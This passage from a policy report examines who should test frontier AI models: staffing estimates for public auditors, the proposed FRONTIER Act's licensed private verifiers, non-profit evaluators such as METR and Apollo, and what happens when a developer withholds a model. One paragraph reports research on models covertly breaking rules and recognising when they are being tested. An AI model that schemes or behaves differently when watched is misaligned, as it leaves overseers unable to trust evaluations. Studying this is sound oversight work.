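The number of developers also matters, because a public body can test products from a few companies more easily than products from thousands. Stein and colleagues measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. For AI, they assumed six companies, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each. That gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, compared with 1,500 for nuclear power and 191 for medical equipment. If the AI market stays that concentrated,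 public testers might be able to keep up with the testing.

One estimate of how many people a government would need scales staff numbers in other industries to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion a year.

| Field | Public auditing staff | Adjusted to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
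| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Accounts, securities and radio devices | 30 or fewer in each | Fewer than 30 in each |

They concluded that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if the risks from AI remain high, but they acknowledge that this estimate is very rough. Adjusting for industry size multiplies the nuclear staff by at least 31 and divides the medical staff by at least six, so the result depends heavily on which industry AI resembles. Industry size is also a poor guide to the number of tests, because a company can double its sales without releasing more models.

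Even the low end of the estimate for medical devices, 100 people, is far more than the US center can afford. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, but they also do research, which these auditing estimates don't cover. A government that took the estimates seriously would have to spend more, leave some tests to others or do less research.

Stein and colleagues (last revised August 2025) also found that the balance can change over time. In aviation, healthcare and several areas of cybersecurity, public bodies learned from long access to companies' information and wrote more standard guidelines, so private auditors could then take over some of the work. Tests of company governance may be ready for private auditors, but tests of how well a model resists a determined attacker mostly aren't.

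### Licensing private evaluators

American lawmakers have proposed moving to private evaluators much sooner. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft would have had the US center license "independent verification organisations", private bodies that audit AI developers. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire one.

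The center would also have kept testing models and writing voluntary standards. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives its budget as $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from developers and verifiers. The center could have paid experts more than the normal federal scale. This is close to a full version of the licensing design, since the same body would have researched testing and supervised the testers.

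The sponsors argued that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, adds that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods, whereas a law that fixed one method would soon be out of date. But verifiers would also compete for customers, and a developer may prefer a lenient one.

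The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills so that different committees could consider them. They introduced the part about verifiers as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would now require a licensed verifier only for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Somewhat smaller developers would need only a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety plans.

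The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would protect the verifiers' independence in several ways. A verifier would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The report would have to describe any important limits on the verifier's access. If the verifier thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

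The developer would still choose its own verifier. Stein and colleagues would accept that only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standard. Checking whether a developer follows its written procedures may meet those conditions, but the FRONTIER Act would also have verifiers assess questions that don't, such as whether a developer's safeguards would stop somebody from building a biological weapon. The government could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers from an approved pool.

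A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate repair that the developer did not make. This gives verifiers a good reason to be strict, but also a reason to list every weakness they can imagine, and a minister reading a list of 200 might miss the three that matter. Self-review also remains a problem, because a verifier that recommends a repair will later assess the result.

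Supervising verifiers takes expertise in evaluation science. Each applicant would propose its own tests and methods, and officials would have to decide whether every part of the plan was adequate. They would also have to revoke licences when methods became obsolete. The June draft gave this job to the US center, which designs tests itself. The FRONTIER Act gives it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could consult expert panels.

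*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions the center and authorises neither a budget nor special hiring powers for the new office. The office would have 180 days to write its main rules. Without researchers of its own, it would probably have to borrow some from the center, which was already losing staff, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety.

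The FRONTIER Act is not yet law. By 18 November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a December vote on a bill that recombined the pieces. But the sponsors are rewriting the act. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a version that would leave stricter state laws in force, and the full text was not yet public on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session begins in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

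### Evaluators outside government

Non-profit groups were testing frontier models before most governments were. METR began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a charity Christiano had founded to work on alignment theory, and became a separate non-profit in 2023. The theorists were a small group working on mathematics, while the evaluators needed engineers, a large collection of tasks and agreements with AI companies. These different needs seem to have been a bigger reason for the split than concern about self-review, since the theorists weren't designing safeguards for the models their colleagues tested.

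METR still does research, but mostly on measurement. In 2025 it published a widely used way of comparing models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It relies on donations and, as of 2025, had taken no payment from developers for evaluating their models, though developers had given it free access and computing credits. But it isn't fully independent, since METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication.

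Apollo Research, founded in Britain in 2023, specialises in testing whether models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It also studies how to prevent this. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published research on training models not to break rules covertly. In their tests, the training reduced one model's rate of covert rule-breaking from about 13% to less than 1%. But the models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

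Apollo tests OpenAI's models for scheming, so that project created the same self-review problem a government institute would have faced. Apollo started with charitable grants and has since taken on commercial work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri list it among Britain's assurance firms. A tester with paying customers depends less on donors, but it has more to lose if a developer dislikes its findings.

Non-profits can choose subjects that a minister would rather avoid, and they can review an institute's work, as METR is doing with the transcripts from AISI's July accident. But they can't easily replace an institute, because they lack routine access to classified information about weapons and no minister can order them to test a particular model.

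### Three months without a model

Suppose a developer gives a powerful new model to a few companies and refuses to let anyone else test it for three months. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the best models will be able to complete tasks about 1.7 times as long by the end of that period.

A combined institute could move its testers to other work within days. They might build a harder hacking range or help the research team study open-weight models, which would leave them better prepared when access returned. The minister would still have no independent account of the new model. The developer might also suspend its joint research with the institute, which would give the director a reason not to complain publicly.

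If the roles were split between two public bodies, the evaluator would lose the most. The research agency could carry on as before, and its staff might know a lot about the new model if the agency had its own agreement with the developer. But a confidentiality clause could prevent them from telling the evaluator, so a government that chose this design would need to decide in advance what the two bodies may share.

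If an evaluator funded outside research through grants, that research would change little, because most grants last longer than three months. But the evaluator couldn't easily ask a mathematician with a two-year grant to switch to studying the model it can't access, and grant holders wouldn't have access either. Its few in-house researchers could compare the developer's published claims with results from older models. This would help somewhat, but the minister would be relying largely on the developer's own tests.

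A licensing law would make it an offence for the largest developers to refuse access. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to give its verifier timely access or pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. One violation lasting 90 days could cost $90 million. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would be losing less than 2% of its revenue for those 90 days, so a determined company could treat the fine as a business expense.

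The law would also give access only to the verifier. If the verifier reported every six months, the refusal could begin and end between two regular reports, and officials might learn of it late. A foreign institute would gain nothing directly. In September 2026 the White House itself asked developers to keep new models from AISI, and an American law about American verifiers would not have helped AISI.

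A non-profit would have no right to a developer's model, but the developer might treat it differently from a foreign government. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, it explained that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so an American non-profit might have had a better chance of testing it. If a developer refused access, a non-profit funded by donations would lose no income, while one paid by the developer would lose its fee. The donation-funded group could also make the refusal public, unless it had signed an agreement not to.
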